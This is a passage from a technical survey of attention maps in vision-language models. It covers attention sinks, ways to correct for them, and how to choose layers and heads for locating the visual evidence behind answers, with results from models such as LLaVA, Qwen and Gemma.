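Gemma 4 has sinks with similar keys, but they function differently. In the sliding-window layers that make up most of the model, the image takes up so many tokens that the question tokens cannot attend to the text sink. A few image tokens act as sinks instead. Their value vectors are of ordinary size, and their contribution is as large as the attention layer's whole output. In Gemma 4 E2B, removing this contribution left an output vector almost unrelated to the original, with a cosine similarity of 0.02.

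Zhang, Martin and colleagues checked this explanation by shrinking the image from about 1,080 tokens to 261, so that the whole prompt fit within reach. The image's share of the question's attention in these layers fell from 51–60 percent to 14–19 percent, and much of it moved to the text before the image. The smaller image is also coarser, which may have contributed to the drop, but a shift of that size fits the idea that the image was acting as a substitute.

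On Gemma 4, the edit left the brightest tokens in place and changed 15 percent of the 12B model's answers, so it did harm without helping. Zhang, Martin and colleagues instead read Gemma's attention only from the layers that can reach the text-sink, where no image token takes a large share of the attention.

The edit can also make small models less accurate. Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 68 to 61 percent, partly because the edit created a new sink at layer 2 that received nearly 1,000 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. Leaving the first quarter of the layers unedited brought accuracy back to 65 percent, close to the 66 percent the unedited model scored in a second run. Even after a successful edit, the token with the most attention in late layers falls on the border of the image several times more often than chance.

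### Moving the sinks' attention to other patches

Because sinks contribute little, Kang and colleagues had instead suggested that a model might do better if the attention on them went to the rest of the image. Their method moves 60 percent of the attention on sinks to other image tokens, but only in heads that already attend mainly to those tokens. It raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 62.0 to 63.5 on GQA, a test of reasoning about scenes, and from 50.0 to 53.7 on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind users. Applying the method to all heads reduced every score to zero.

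Zhang, Martin and colleagues tried a version of Kang and colleagues' method on Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. Attention on the target object rose up to 2.6-fold in Qwen3-VL-8B and two- to threefold in InternVL3.5-8B, but accuracy stayed flat in both. Kang and colleagues take attention from both text sinks and image sinks, while the later version takes it only from image sinks, so the original gains could come from a larger total of attention on the image. The later result still matters for grounding scores because it shows that attention on the right object can more than double without improving the answers.

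### Choosing a region to enlarge

A cleaner map should help a system that uses it to decide where to zoom in. Zhang, Martin and colleagues let each model reason in text for at least 32 tokens, until its uncertainty about the next token exceeded an entropy of 1 nat. They then cropped the window with the most attention, one third of the image's width and height, and inserted it into the reasoning as a second image. The map came from a separate pass over the prompt, so the edit never affected the model that wrote the answer.

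Across ten models and four benchmarks, this "re-look" raised accuracy by 4.3 points on average and helped in 39 of 40 combinations. Most of that gain comes from showing the model an enlarged crop rather than from removing sinks. In the 28 combinations with results for both maps, using the raw map raised accuracy by 2.9 points and using the cleaned map raised it by 4.1. The other 12 were Gemma 4 runs without any key edit.

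On V\*Bench, Qwen3-VL-8B's raw map missed the target in 78 percent of crops, and the cleaned map missed it in 10 percent. Cleaning had a much smaller effect on accuracy, which rose by 2.1 points with the raw map and 3.7 with the cleaned one. The cleaned map did statistically significantly better than the raw map in seven of the 28 combinations and never significantly worse. In models with weak sinks, the two maps chose nearly the same crops. The trigger fired on more than 90 percent of questions for six of the ten models, and without a comparison to cropping at random moments, the results don't show that waiting for uncertainty helps.

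### Dividing by the map for a generic prompt

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, whose *MLLMs Know Where to Look* predates the key edit, remove question-independent attention without identifying any sinks. They run the model twice on the same image $x$, once with the question $q$ and once with a generic instruction $q'$, "Write a general description of the image." They then divide one map by the other, patch by patch:

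$$A_{\text{rel}}(x,q)=\frac{A(x,q)}{A(x,q')}$$

Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.30 under both the question and the generic prompt, while the patch with the bus number has 0.02 under the question and 0.005 under the generic prompt. In the raw map, the sink is 15 times brighter than the number. Dividing each weight under the question by the weight under the generic prompt gives the sink a value of 1 and the number a value of 4.

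This works as long as the sink's weight is similar under both prompts, which is plausible because sinks were stable across the ten models Zhang, Martin and colleagues studied. A generic description also requires attention to the picture's main subject, so in a close-up of a bus, both maps may highlight the bus and the division would cancel it. Division can also exaggerate small differences between tiny weights. A patch with a weight of 0.00001 under the generic prompt and 0.0001 under the question gets a value of 10, which is higher than the value for the bus number in the example. The resulting values are no longer shares of attention, so their sum doesn't show how much the model attended to the image.

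Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues used relative attention to find out why models struggle with small details. They sorted questions from TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, by the size of the text that held the answer. LLaVA-1.5 answered 50.7 percent correctly when the text covered at least 5 percent of the picture, but 39.4 percent when it covered less than 0.5 percent. Adding a crop around the correct text raised accuracy to 57.0 percent for the large text and 70.0 percent for the small text. The models could evidently read the small text once it was enlarged, but they might also have failed to find it in the full picture.

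To separate the two explanations, they added up the relative attention inside the box around the correct text and divided it by the average for all boxes of that size in the image. A ratio of 1 would mean that the correct box received no more relative attention than average. In four models (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.5), the average ratio was significantly above 1 in most layers, and it was similarly high whether the answer was right or wrong. They concluded that the models can locate the relevant region but can't make out its details.

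The ratio supports a weaker version of that claim. The questions are all about text, and most boxes of the same size elsewhere in a photograph contain no text. A model could therefore score above 1 by attending to any text more than it would for a general description, without finding the right sign. The average can also be above 1 even if the map highlights other regions in many of the images.

The cropping experiment is a more practical test that uses no human-drawn boxes. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues slid windows of several sizes over the relative attention map, picked one whose total attention was high and stood out from that of neighboring windows, and gave the model that crop along with the full image.

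| Model and benchmark | No crop | Crop from relative attention |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, TextVQA | 47.8 | 55.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, V\*Bench | 42.4 | 62.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, GQA | 60.5 | 61.0 |
| InstructBLIP, TextVQA | 33.5 | 45.4 |
| InstructBLIP, V\*Bench | 35.6 | 42.4 |

The gains are largest where details are small, and scores on GQA, which mostly concerns larger objects, hardly change. However, much of the gain on V\*Bench comes from computing attention separately for blocks of each image. The researchers did this because the images are so large that shrinking them to the model's input size can erase the object. Without this step, LLaVA-1.5 scored 47.6 instead of 62.3.

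On TextVQA, crops chosen by relative attention beat crops from three separate vision models, the best of which reached 49.4 percent with LLaVA-1.5. Weighting attention by its gradient did slightly better than relative attention, at 56.1 percent, and needs no generic prompt. The main comparison doesn't include crops from the undivided map, so it can't show how much the division contributed. Choosing a crop from relative attention took 1.16 seconds on a graphics card, compared with 0.17 seconds for each token of an answer. A single crop also helped little with questions about counting or about relations between objects.

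### Attention that rises toward the bottom of the image

Sinks are a few isolated patches, but attention can also be uneven across the whole picture. *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) averaged the attention from text tokens to each image token in LLaVA-1.5-7B over many images. This average rose steadily from the first image token to the last. Since the tokens run row by row from the top, the bottom of a picture gets more attention whatever it shows. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to recency bias, the tendency of language models to attend more to recent tokens.

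They fit a curve to the average,

$$f(x)=\mu e^{\sigma x}$$

where $x$ runs from 0 for the first image token to 1 for the last, and divide each token's attention by the curve's value at its position. The parameter $\sigma$ measures the strength of the bias. For the attention used by FastV, a method that speeds up models by discarding image tokens with little attention, $\sigma$ was 0.91 on VQA 2.0. By that curve, the last token gets about 2.5 times as much attention as the first. The correction reduced $\sigma$ to −0.01.

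Keeping only the highest-scoring tokens, as FastV does, makes the bias worse because a small advantage in score can decide whether a token is kept. The same curve, fitted to how often FastV kept each token, had a $\sigma$ of 2.56, so the last token was about 13 times as likely to be kept as the first. A map that shows only its top few patches will have the same problem.

Padding can also receive attention that does not depend on the question. LLaVA-1.5 pads images that aren't square, and the padding can contain attention sinks. Filling it with a constant color or random noise made little difference to accuracy. Filling it with a mirror image of the picture moved the sinks into the background of the real image, but improved accuracy only slightly. Zhao and colleagues therefore set the attention on padding to zero.

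They tested both corrections by measuring how well LLaVA-1.5-7B answered with 128 of its 576 image tokens. Across ten benchmarks, FastV's average rose from 59.6 to 62.5, close to the full model's 63.1. Five other pruning methods also improved. On three of the benchmarks, correcting for position alone raised FastV's average from 62.0 to 64.0, removing padding alone raised it to 64.2, and doing both raised it only to 64.6. The two corrections seem to overlap, probably because a wide picture has padding at the bottom.

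These experiments show that the corrected ranking keeps more of the patches that matter for answers, but they don't measure whether a map falls on the right object. The method assumes that an average over many images contains no content. Photographs often have sky at the top and objects lower down, so part of the rise may be a reasonable response to image content, and the division would remove that part too. The correction follows token order, so it can't fix a bias toward the left or right edge. It will probably carry over poorly to models that handle position differently, since Zhao and colleagues fitted it to LLaVA models.

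Dividing by the average map itself, instead of a curve fitted to it, gave FastV an average of 59.8, compared with 61.7 for the curve, because the average for each token is noisy. Removing the model's position encoding when computing the attention scores gave an even lower average of 58.4.

### Whether sinks carry information

Deleting sinks is justified only if they carry no useful information, and Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue in *To Sink or Not to Sink* that some do carry it. They distinguish sinks that arise in the language model from those that arise earlier, in the vision encoder. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, three to five tokens per image leave the encoder with unusually long vectors, and the language model gives them about seven times as much attention as other image tokens. Inside the language model, these tokens have large values in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263, not in the two that Kang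 and colleagues use.

Luo and colleagues tested what the encoder's sink tokens contain. They blocked attention to the image tokens, ran the tokens through the language model and recorded the words it predicted from each. For 300 pictures of cats, the sinks were strongly associated with "cat," while other tokens gave far fewer related words. Pictures of people gave a similar result. They also ran a model on only the encoder's sinks or only the remaining tokens, using 600 questions from five benchmarks. With only the sinks, the model did well on questions that required an overall impression of a simple image. Removing the sinks improved performance on questions about local details in complex images.

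Without changes to training, the practical benefit was small. Moving the encoder's sinks to the front of the image sequence let every later patch attend to them. This raised one model's score on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, from 49.4 to 51.2. Averages over four other benchmarks rose by at most 0.4 points in the four models tested.

Luo and colleagues suggest that earlier work may have confused the encoder's sinks with those that arise in the language model. The results are easier to reconcile than the papers' titles suggest, because the studies looked at different tokens and used different questions. A token with seven times the attention of other patches falls far below the threshold of Zhang, Martin and colleagues, who require 100 times uniform attention, although they measured at the layer where sinks are strongest. Their benchmarks also consist largely of questions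 about small details, for which Luo and colleagues found the encoder's sinks unhelpful. In Gemma 4, even sinks that arise in the language model can affect the output.

Whether to remove an informative sink depends on the claim. A token that summarizes the whole scene carries no information specific to its position in the grid, so it is misleading on a map of where an object is. But deleting that token could remove real evidence if the claim is that the answer depends on the image.

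### Choosing among the corrections

All of these corrections need an open model, and most need it to run in the slower mode that keeps the full attention weights.

| Correction | Access needed | Extra cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking by hidden dimensions | Hidden states and the model's sink dimensions | Very small | Misses sinks that lack large values in those dimensions |
| Key edit | Keys, and the ability to change them during a run | Small, or one more pass over the prompt if the answering model stays unedited | Changes Gemma 4's answers without clearing its maps; can create new sinks in small models |
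| Relative attention | Attention weights for two prompts | One more pass over the prompt | Cancels objects that the generic prompt also highlights; inflates tiny weights |
| Position curve | Attention maps for many images | One fit per model, then very small | Removes real content if relevant objects tend to be low in the picture |
| Removing padding | The location of the padding | Almost none | Does nothing for sinks inside the picture |

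Relative attention is the easiest to apply to an unfamiliar model, because it requires no knowledge of how that model's sinks work. The key edit is better for measuring small changes in attention between patches, because it leaves most weights in their original proportions, but it needs checking on each new model, for example by comparing the model's answers with and without the edit. Removing padding is worthwhile whichever method is used.

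Choosing a different layer sometimes makes the correction less important. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the raw map's top token was never in the target box at the layer where sinks are strongest, but the raw map succeeded on 80 percent of the same images at its best layer.

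## Choosing the layers

The 80 percent result relies on hindsight, because finding the best layer required the boxes around the target objects. Without boxes, a researcher has to choose layers in advance, and the published advice conflicts. Some papers recommend the middle layers and others the deep ones, while papers on speeding up models report that the deep layers hardly need the image.

Much of the conflict comes from mixing up three measurements. Amount is the share of a token's attention that goes to the image. *Buried in Textual Debt* (2026) computes it for a text token $i$ in layer $\ell$ by adding up the weights on all image tokens $\mathcal I$ and averaging over the layer's $H$ heads:

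$$a_i^{(\ell)}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j\in\mathcal I}A_{ij}^{(\ell,h)}$$

Placement is how well a layer's attention within the image falls on the relevant region. It is independent of amount, since a layer could put 1 percent of its attention on the image and all of that on the bus. Effect is how much the output worsens when a researcher blocks the layer's attention to the image tokens.

### How much attention the image gets

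*Boosting Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Tokens Withdrawal for Rapid Inference* (Lin, Lin et al., 2024) measured how LLaVA-1.5-7B's output tokens distributed their attention in each layer, using 400 questions from four benchmarks. The image's share fell sharply in the first few layers. In the middle and deep layers, the 35 system prompt tokens received at least 80 percent of the attention, while the 576 image tokens together received about 5 percent.

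FastV, the pruning method from the previous section, relies on this drop. Most image tokens get little attention after the second layer, so FastV discards half of the image tokens at that point. In Lin and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, this lowered the POPE score from 85.8 to 82.5 and hardly changed five other benchmarks.

After the drop, the image's share can rise again. *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) found that in InternVL2-76B, which has 80 layers, the share was high in layers 0 to 5, fell steeply, and recovered somewhat in layers 20 to 40. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar recovery in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first layer spread attention almost evenly over the image, layers 6 to 11 gave the image little attention, and deeper layers gave it gradually more. A paper can therefore report a decline with depth if it starts from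 the first layer, or a rise if it starts from the sixth.

Liu, Chen and colleagues measured attention per token by dividing the average weight on an image token by the average weight across all input tokens. If the image makes up 90 percent of the tokens and gets 5 percent of the attention, the result is 0.05/0.90, or about 0.06. If it gets half of the attention, the result is only 0.56. An image can therefore receive more total attention than the text but less attention per token.

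Other model families distribute attention differently across layers. *FlowMM* (2025) reports that in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, attention between image and text is low in the shallow layers and higher in deeper ones. *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (2026) reports that when the prompt contains four worked examples with images, the same model attends more to the examples' text than to their images in every layer. Gemma-3-12B alternates between layers that attend more to the text and layers that attend more to the images.

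The amount also depends on whether one measures attention weights or tokens' contributions. Wei, Shi and Inoue (2024), in *Phase Diagram of Vision Large Language Models Inference*, scaled each weight by the length of the vector that the token contributes. By this measure, the last text token's attention in InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 increased through the middle and later layers and dropped only in the last few. This is evidence against a steady decline, but it is thin because it consists of heatmaps for only 50 images, and the first few tokens dominate those heatmaps.

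### Where the attention falls

Liu, Chen and colleagues next looked at which patches received attention. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention in the shallow layers showed no clear spatial pattern. In layers 16 to 26, it was sparse and concentrated, and in their examples it fell on the region that contained the answer.

Liu, Chen and colleagues then checked whether this also happened when the model answered wrongly. They used VisualCoT, a collection of question sets that includes boxes people drew around the evidence for each answer. In six models from the LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 families, the deeper layers gave more attention to tokens inside the boxes than to tokens outside, for wrong answers as well as right ones. In one wrong answer, a model's attention was on the right part of the picture, but it replied that the image did not contain the evidence. They call this "seeing but not believing."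 They suggest that the language model's expectations override the image, or that the model fails to use the information it has taken from the image, as text models sometimes ignore a retrieved document.

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues had found the same pattern, but their explanation was that the models find the region and can't make out its details. Attention maps can't show which explanation is right, because a model that misreads the 29 on the bus as 24 attends to the same patches as a model that reads 29 and then doesn't use it in its answer.

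To help models use the evidence, Liu, Chen and colleagues built a highlighting method called Visual Evidence Augmentation (VEA). It works as follows:

1. On 100 labelled TextVQA questions, score each layer's map by its AUC for ranking patches with evidence above the rest. Keep the best tenth of the layers.
2. For a new question, average the maps from those layers, using the attention behind the first answer token.
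3. If a patch is more than ten times as bright as its brightest neighbor, replace its value with the average of its neighbors. Then blur the map.
4. Darken the picture where the map is low, and ask the question again with the darkened picture.

For a map value $e$ between 0 and 1, the new brightness of a pixel is

$$\hat I=\left(\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,e\right)I$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, a region with a map value of zero keeps half its brightness, so the model can still see the surroundings.

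Choosing layers improved placement considerably. The table gives the AUC in percent, averaged over four question sets that require reading text in pictures or documents.

| Layers used | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 68.2 | 59.4 | 51.3 | 56.5 | 55.4 |
| All | 75.9 | 68.5 | 57.0 | 59.5 | 61.8 |
| Second half | 78.0 | 79.5 | 67.6 | 65.9 | 68.1 |
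| Best tenth on 100 examples | 83.6 | 85.2 | 79.1 | 80.0 | 81.2 |

Attention averaged over all layers of Qwen2.5-VL-32B locates the evidence little better than guessing, although attention in some individual layers locates it well. Using only the final layer is also unreliable. A method that does this scored 75.2 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B but 51.2 on Gemma 3 4B.

Highlighting raised the share of exactly correct answers by 5.7 points on average over eight models, and by 11.1 points in LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Extracting attention from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models used up the graphics card's memory, so Liu, Chen and colleagues made the highlights for those four models with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Those four models gained 5.8 points on average, and the four that used their own attention gained 5.5. A good highlight evidently helps whether or not the answering model had found the region itself, so the gains are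 weaker evidence for "seeing but not believing" than they appear.

The prompt used with the highlighted picture also included a new instruction to use only words from the picture, which is useful when the score requires an exact match. A different instruction, to focus on the visual evidence, had almost no effect on its own, but Liu, Chen and colleagues report no run that combined the new prompt with a randomly placed highlight. In their ablation, choosing layers by AUC accounted for 2.4 points of the score and blurring for 5.1.

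Even a well-chosen layer can contain sinks. *Where Does Vision Meet Language?* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) marked the relevant region and the bright irrelevant regions in 1,000 TextVQA images. In LLaVA-1.5, attention on the relevant region rose gradually with depth, while the irrelevant regions stayed bright in every layer. The paper therefore subtracts an earlier layer's map from the final layer's, which cancels whatever is bright in both.

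### When the model can do without the image tokens

Lin and colleagues tested whether LLaVA-1.5-7B still needs its image tokens in later layers, where they receive little attention. They removed all the image tokens after layer 16, leaving only text tokens for the remaining 16 layers. The model then scored 1,872 on MME, a set of yes-or-no questions covering 14 kinds of task, compared with 1,866 for the full model and 971 with no image. With a blank white image in the first 16 layers, it scored 845. By layer 16, the text tokens already contained information from the image, which was misleading when the image was blank.

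They choose the removal layer using a sample of 20 questions. Starting at layer 5, they remove the image tokens and compare the model's output probabilities with those of the full model. The removal layer is the first one where the KL divergence falls below 0.003. Removing the tokens at a random layer between 8 and 24 instead lowered the POPE score from 85.8 to 76.1. With the same approach, removing the tokens at layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2-VL-2B and layer 16 of 32 in InternVL2-4B barely changed the average score over six benchmarks.

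Those benchmarks contain few questions that require reading small text. In *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) included such questions and found that the removal layer depends on the task. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they could remove all image tokens from about layer 15 for questions about objects or general knowledge, but only from layer 24 for questions about text in the picture. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model with 28 layers, the corresponding layers were 20 and 27, so it uses image tokens almost to the last layer when reading text.

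Removing image tokens earlier lowers performance. Wu and colleagues compared two ways of halving the number of image tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Both used the same pruning method in the shallow layers, but in the deep layers one removed every remaining image token and the other kept a random selection. On TextVQA, the first scored 75.8 and the second 82.8, against 85.4 for the full model. On MMBench, a broader test, they scored 79.4 and 79.9. The 2024 result therefore holds for a 2025 model on general questions, but not on questions about text in images.

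Wu and colleagues also measured how much each image token matters. They removed every image token except token $k$ at layer $\ell$, recorded the probability of the correct answer's first token $y$, then removed token $k$ as well:

$$I_\ell(k)=p_\ell(y\mid \text{only image token } k)-p_\ell(y\mid \text{no image tokens})$$

In the early layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, this value varied widely across the picture. In a baseball scene, it was high around the player and low on the grass. The differences shrank from layer 9 onward, and by layer 16 the value was close to zero for nearly all tokens. From layer 14 onward, pruning tokens by attention preserved no more of this information than pruning them at random. The measure tests tokens one at a time, so it can miss a digit that spans several patches, but the experiments that removed all image tokens at once are consistent with these results.

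Song and colleagues instead set the image tokens' vectors to zero at a chosen layer, in seven models. Zeroing them at certain early layers nearly destroyed performance, but zeroing them beyond layers 18 to 20 did little harm. In LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and two other models, accuracy fell again when the vectors were zeroed at a late layer, such as layer 29. They call this a review layer and suggest that the model uses the image again there before it answers.

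That explanation is doubtful. If the zeroed vectors pass on to the next layer, zeroing them at layer 25 also leaves layer 29 without the image, yet zeroing at layer 25 did little harm. *HiDrop* (2026) likewise reports almost no loss from removing LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens beyond layer 24. The late drop may instead occur because zeroed tokens, unlike removed ones, stay in the sequence and can still draw attention. The Qwen models did not show this drop.

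The newest model in these removal experiments is Qwen2.5-VL, from early 2025. Hybrids such as Qwen3.5 would need a different test, because deleting the image tokens partway through would not remove the copy of the image held in their linear-attention layers.

### Information that reaches the answer through the question

Removing the image tokens is harmless in deep layers because the text tokens already hold the information the model needs. To trace how that information reaches the text tokens, Kaduri and colleagues had InternVL2-76B describe 80 COCO photographs with and without attention knockout, which blocked chosen links from the image. GPT-4 listed the objects in each description, and they computed an F1 score for the overlap between the two lists. Identical lists score 1, but because of mismatches in GPT-4's lists, even descriptions that barely changed scored about 0.8.

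| Tokens cut off from the image | Layers | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | all | 0.4 |
| Question tokens | all | 0 |
| Generated tokens, question tokens or both | all except 20–40 | 0.75–0.81 |

The last row shows that a quarter of the layers carry nearly all the necessary flow. Blocking the links only after layer 40 also made little difference. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the important layers were 4 to 20, about half the network.

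The first row shows that the model can describe an image even when its generated tokens never attend to it. The question comes after the image, so its tokens pick up image content as they pass through the layers, and the generated tokens then get that content from them. The question was only "describe the image," and its tokens made up less than 5 percent of the sequence, but they received over 60 percent of the attention. The image content they carry is coarse. For a photograph of pigeons around a half-eaten bagel, the model still mentioned a pigeon but left out the bagel and a plastic spoon. For a photograph of a marine in a white cap, it left out the phone in his hand and described the cap as black.

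Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the question tokens retain the type of scene better than colors. Kaduri and colleagues kept only the question tokens from the request to describe the image and used them to answer new yes-or-no questions. Accuracy was 73.5 percent on the type of scene but 46.7 percent on colors, where guessing gives 50. Adding the 5 percent of image tokens with the most attention raised color accuracy to 80 percent.

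When the question tokens were blocked from attending to the image, the model replied that it was unable to describe images. The F1 of zero therefore reflects a refusal rather than a bad description. The blocked tokens included the last prompt token, which produces the first word of the answer, so the model had no image content when it began its reply. Once it had written "I'm sorry", the rest of the refusal was likely to follow. The experiment shows that the question tokens are necessary, but not that everything in a normal description passes through them.

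*From Vision to Language* (Testa, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an even stronger dependence on the prompt in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The models watched short videos and chose between two Italian sentences, such as "The girl is upset because of a cockroach" and the same sentence with a loud noise as the cause. The table shows percent accuracy, computed from the reported changes.

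| | Qwen2.5-VL, spatial | Qwen2.5-VL, causal | LLaVA-OneVision, spatial | LLaVA-OneVision, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 67 | 81 | 68 | 81 |
| Answer tokens cut off from the video | 67 | 81 | 67 | 81 |
| Prompt text cut off from the video | 55 | 66 | 57 | 68 |
| No video | 54 | 62 | 55 | 66 |

Blocking the prompt text from attending to the video hurt performance almost as much as removing the video, even though the answer tokens could still attend to every frame. The models took in the video mainly at the tokens of the two candidate sentences, especially the nouns. Blocking only the instruction to choose a description made little difference. On pairs about the order of events, both models did worse than chance even with the video, so those results are harder to interpret.

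The task favors the indirect route because both candidates are already in the prompt, so the model can compare them with the video before it begins to answer. In free description, however, Kaduri and colleagues found that the generated tokens fetch fine details directly from the image. They took 231 objects that disappeared from the descriptions when the generated tokens were cut off from the image, and checked the attention maps of the words naming them in the original descriptions. In the middle layers, the brightest point was on the object, or within one token of it, for almost 73 percent of these objects. This figure covers only details that the model had to fetch directly, so it is little guide to the objects that stayed in the descriptions.

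An answer token's attention map therefore leaves out visual information that reached the answer through the question. Suppose that in layer 10 the word "bus" in the question attends to the bus in the photograph, and in layer 18 the last prompt token attends to the word "bus." The last token's map can show little or no attention to the bus in the photograph even though the answer depends on it. So a low grounding score at the answer is weak evidence that the model ignored the picture, especially for coarse content or multiple-choice questions. Maps from the question tokens can reveal the first step, but they don't show whether the answer used the information those tokens gathered.

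### The findings on one scale

Layer 20 is past the middle of LLaVA-1.5-7B but only a quarter of the way through InternVL2-76B, so the table gives each layer number divided by the number of layers in the model. Some papers number layers from zero and others from one, so these fractions can be off by a few hundredths.

| Measurement | Model (layers) | Finding | Layers | Fraction of depth | Source |
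|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32) | Very little attention on the image | after 5 | after 0.16 | Lin and colleagues |
| Amount | InternVL2-76B (80) | Image's share recovers | 20–40 | 0.25–0.50 | Kaduri and colleagues |
| Placement | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32) | Best four layers | 14–19 | 0.44–0.59 | Liu, Chen and colleagues |
| Placement | LLaVA-1.5-13B (40) | Best four layers | 13–16 | 0.33–0.40 | Liu, Chen and colleagues |
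| Placement | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (28) | Best three layers | 18–24 | 0.64–0.86 | Liu, Chen and colleagues |
| Placement | Qwen2.5-VL-32B (64) | Best seven layers | 49–56 | 0.77–0.88 | Liu, Chen and colleagues |
| Placement | Gemma 3 4B (34) | Best four layers | 17–23 | 0.50–0.68 | Liu, Chen and colleagues |
| Placement | Gemma 3 27B (62) | Best seven layers | 35–58 | 0.56–0.94 | Liu, Chen and colleagues |
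| Effect | InternVL2-76B (80) | These layers suffice for descriptions | 20–40 | 0.25–0.50 | Kaduri and colleagues |
| Effect | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32) | These layers carry most of the flow | 4–20 | 0.13–0.63 | Kaduri and colleagues |
| Effect | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32) | Image removable, general questions | from 15 | from 0.47 | Wu and colleagues |
| Effect | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32) | Image removable, reading text | from 24 | from 0.75 | Wu and colleagues |
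| Effect | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (28) | Image removable, general questions | from 20 | from 0.71 | Wu and colleagues |
| Effect | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (28) | Image removable, reading text | from 27 | from 0.96 | Wu and colleagues |

The disagreement over "middle" and "deep" layers is partly about terminology. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Kaduri and colleagues take their maps from layers 16 to 24, which they call middle layers, while Liu, Chen and colleagues call layers 16 to 26 deep.

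The best layers differ by model family. LLaVA's are near the middle, and Qwen's are closer to the output. Gemma's recur at intervals, which Liu, Chen and colleagues don't explain. Gemma 3 has five sliding-window layers for every global-attention layer, so its good layers might be expected to recur every six layers. Four of the seven layers chosen for the 27B model (35, 41, 47 and 53) are six apart, as are two of the four chosen for the 4B model (17 and 23). Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

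The choice of layer also depends on the query position. Question tokens have to receive image information before the answer tokens can get it from them, so the most useful layers may be earlier for question tokens than for answer tokens. Some papers average maps over a whole description, which mixes words that depend on the image with words that don't.

The choice of measurement causes the most confusion. The layers whose attention falls most accurately on the relevant part of the image can come after the point where the image tokens can be removed without changing the answer. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the most accurate layers are 18, 22 and 24. All three come before that point for questions about text, but layers 22 and 24 come after it for a question about whether there is a bottle on the table. Their maps might show the bottle clearly, but deleting the whole image at layer 22 would probably leave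 the answer unchanged. Such maps can support a claim about where the bottle is, but they are weak evidence that the answer depends on the attention they show.

### Choosing layers on a small labelled set

A researcher with a new model can choose layers with a modest amount of labelling:

1. **Collect examples.** Take about 200 questions of the kind the maps are for, and draw a box around the evidence for each. Split them into two halves, with no picture in both. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that about 100 examples gave a stable choice.
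2. **Fix everything else first.** Settle the prompt, the query position and any correction for sinks. *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) reports that asking a model to reason step by step spreads its attention away from the relevant region, so layers chosen with a short-answer prompt may not suit a reasoning prompt.
3. **Score every layer on the first half.** Use a measure that matches the purpose. Suppose 10 of 576 patches contain evidence, and only one sink outshines them. The AUC is 565/566, or almost perfect, but the brightest patch is wrong. For a heat map the AUC may be good enough, while for choosing a crop the position of the brightest patch or window matters more.
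4. **Keep a few layers.** The best tenth is a reasonable start. In Qwen3.5-9B, with its eight ordinary attention layers, that means one layer.
5. **Score the choice on the second half.** Compare it with the average of all layers and the average of the deeper half. The winner among dozens of layers partly owes its score to luck, so the score on the first half will be too high.
6. **Try another kind of question.** VEA's layers, chosen on TextVQA, also beat the deeper half on documents, receipts and infographics. All of these involve reading text, so the result doesn't show that the same layers would find a bottle or a dog.
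7. **Measure the effect.** Remove all image tokens from the earliest chosen layer onward and compare the outputs with the full model's, as Lin and colleagues do. If the outputs hardly change, the maps can still show where something is, but a claim about what the answer depended on needs evidence from earlier layers.

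## Choosing the heads

Even a good layer has both useful and useless heads. One head's map may fall on the bus while another's falls on an attention sink. Researchers choose heads either by where their attention falls or by how much the output changes when a head is blocked. The two methods often pick different heads, because a head can have a neat map but little influence on the answer.

### Localization heads

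Kang and colleagues choose their localization heads by attention pattern alone. Their procedure needs pictures with descriptions but no bounding boxes. It measures each head's attention from the last text token and leaves out the first two layers.

The first criterion is the attention sum, the share of a head's attention that goes to the image tokens $\mathcal I$:

$$S_{\text{img}}^{\ell,h}=\sum_{i\in\mathcal I}a_i^{\ell,h}$$

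For each head, Kang and colleagues averaged the share of attention that goes to the image over 1,000 random examples from RefCOCO's training set, then sorted the heads by that average. They put the threshold where the sorted curve bends most sharply. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the threshold was 0.24, so a head passes if, on average, at least 24 percent of its attention goes to the image.

The second criterion, spatial entropy, measures how scattered a map is. Mark every patch whose weight is above the map's mean, then group marked patches that touch, including diagonally, into clusters $C_1,\dots,C_N$. The entropy is

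$$H=-\sum_{n=1}^{N}P(C_n)\log P(C_n),\qquad P(C_n)=\frac{|C_n|}{\sum_{m}|C_m|}$$

A single cluster of 25 patches has an entropy of 0. With natural logarithms, clusters of 20, 4 and 1 patches give 0.60, and 25 separate patches give 3.22. Kang and colleagues state a range of 0 to 1, but the formula has no such upper limit.

A head's selection frequency is how often, across the 1,000 examples, it is among the ten heads with the lowest entropy of those that pass the threshold. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, head 24 of layer 14 has the highest selection frequency, followed by head 13 of the same layer.

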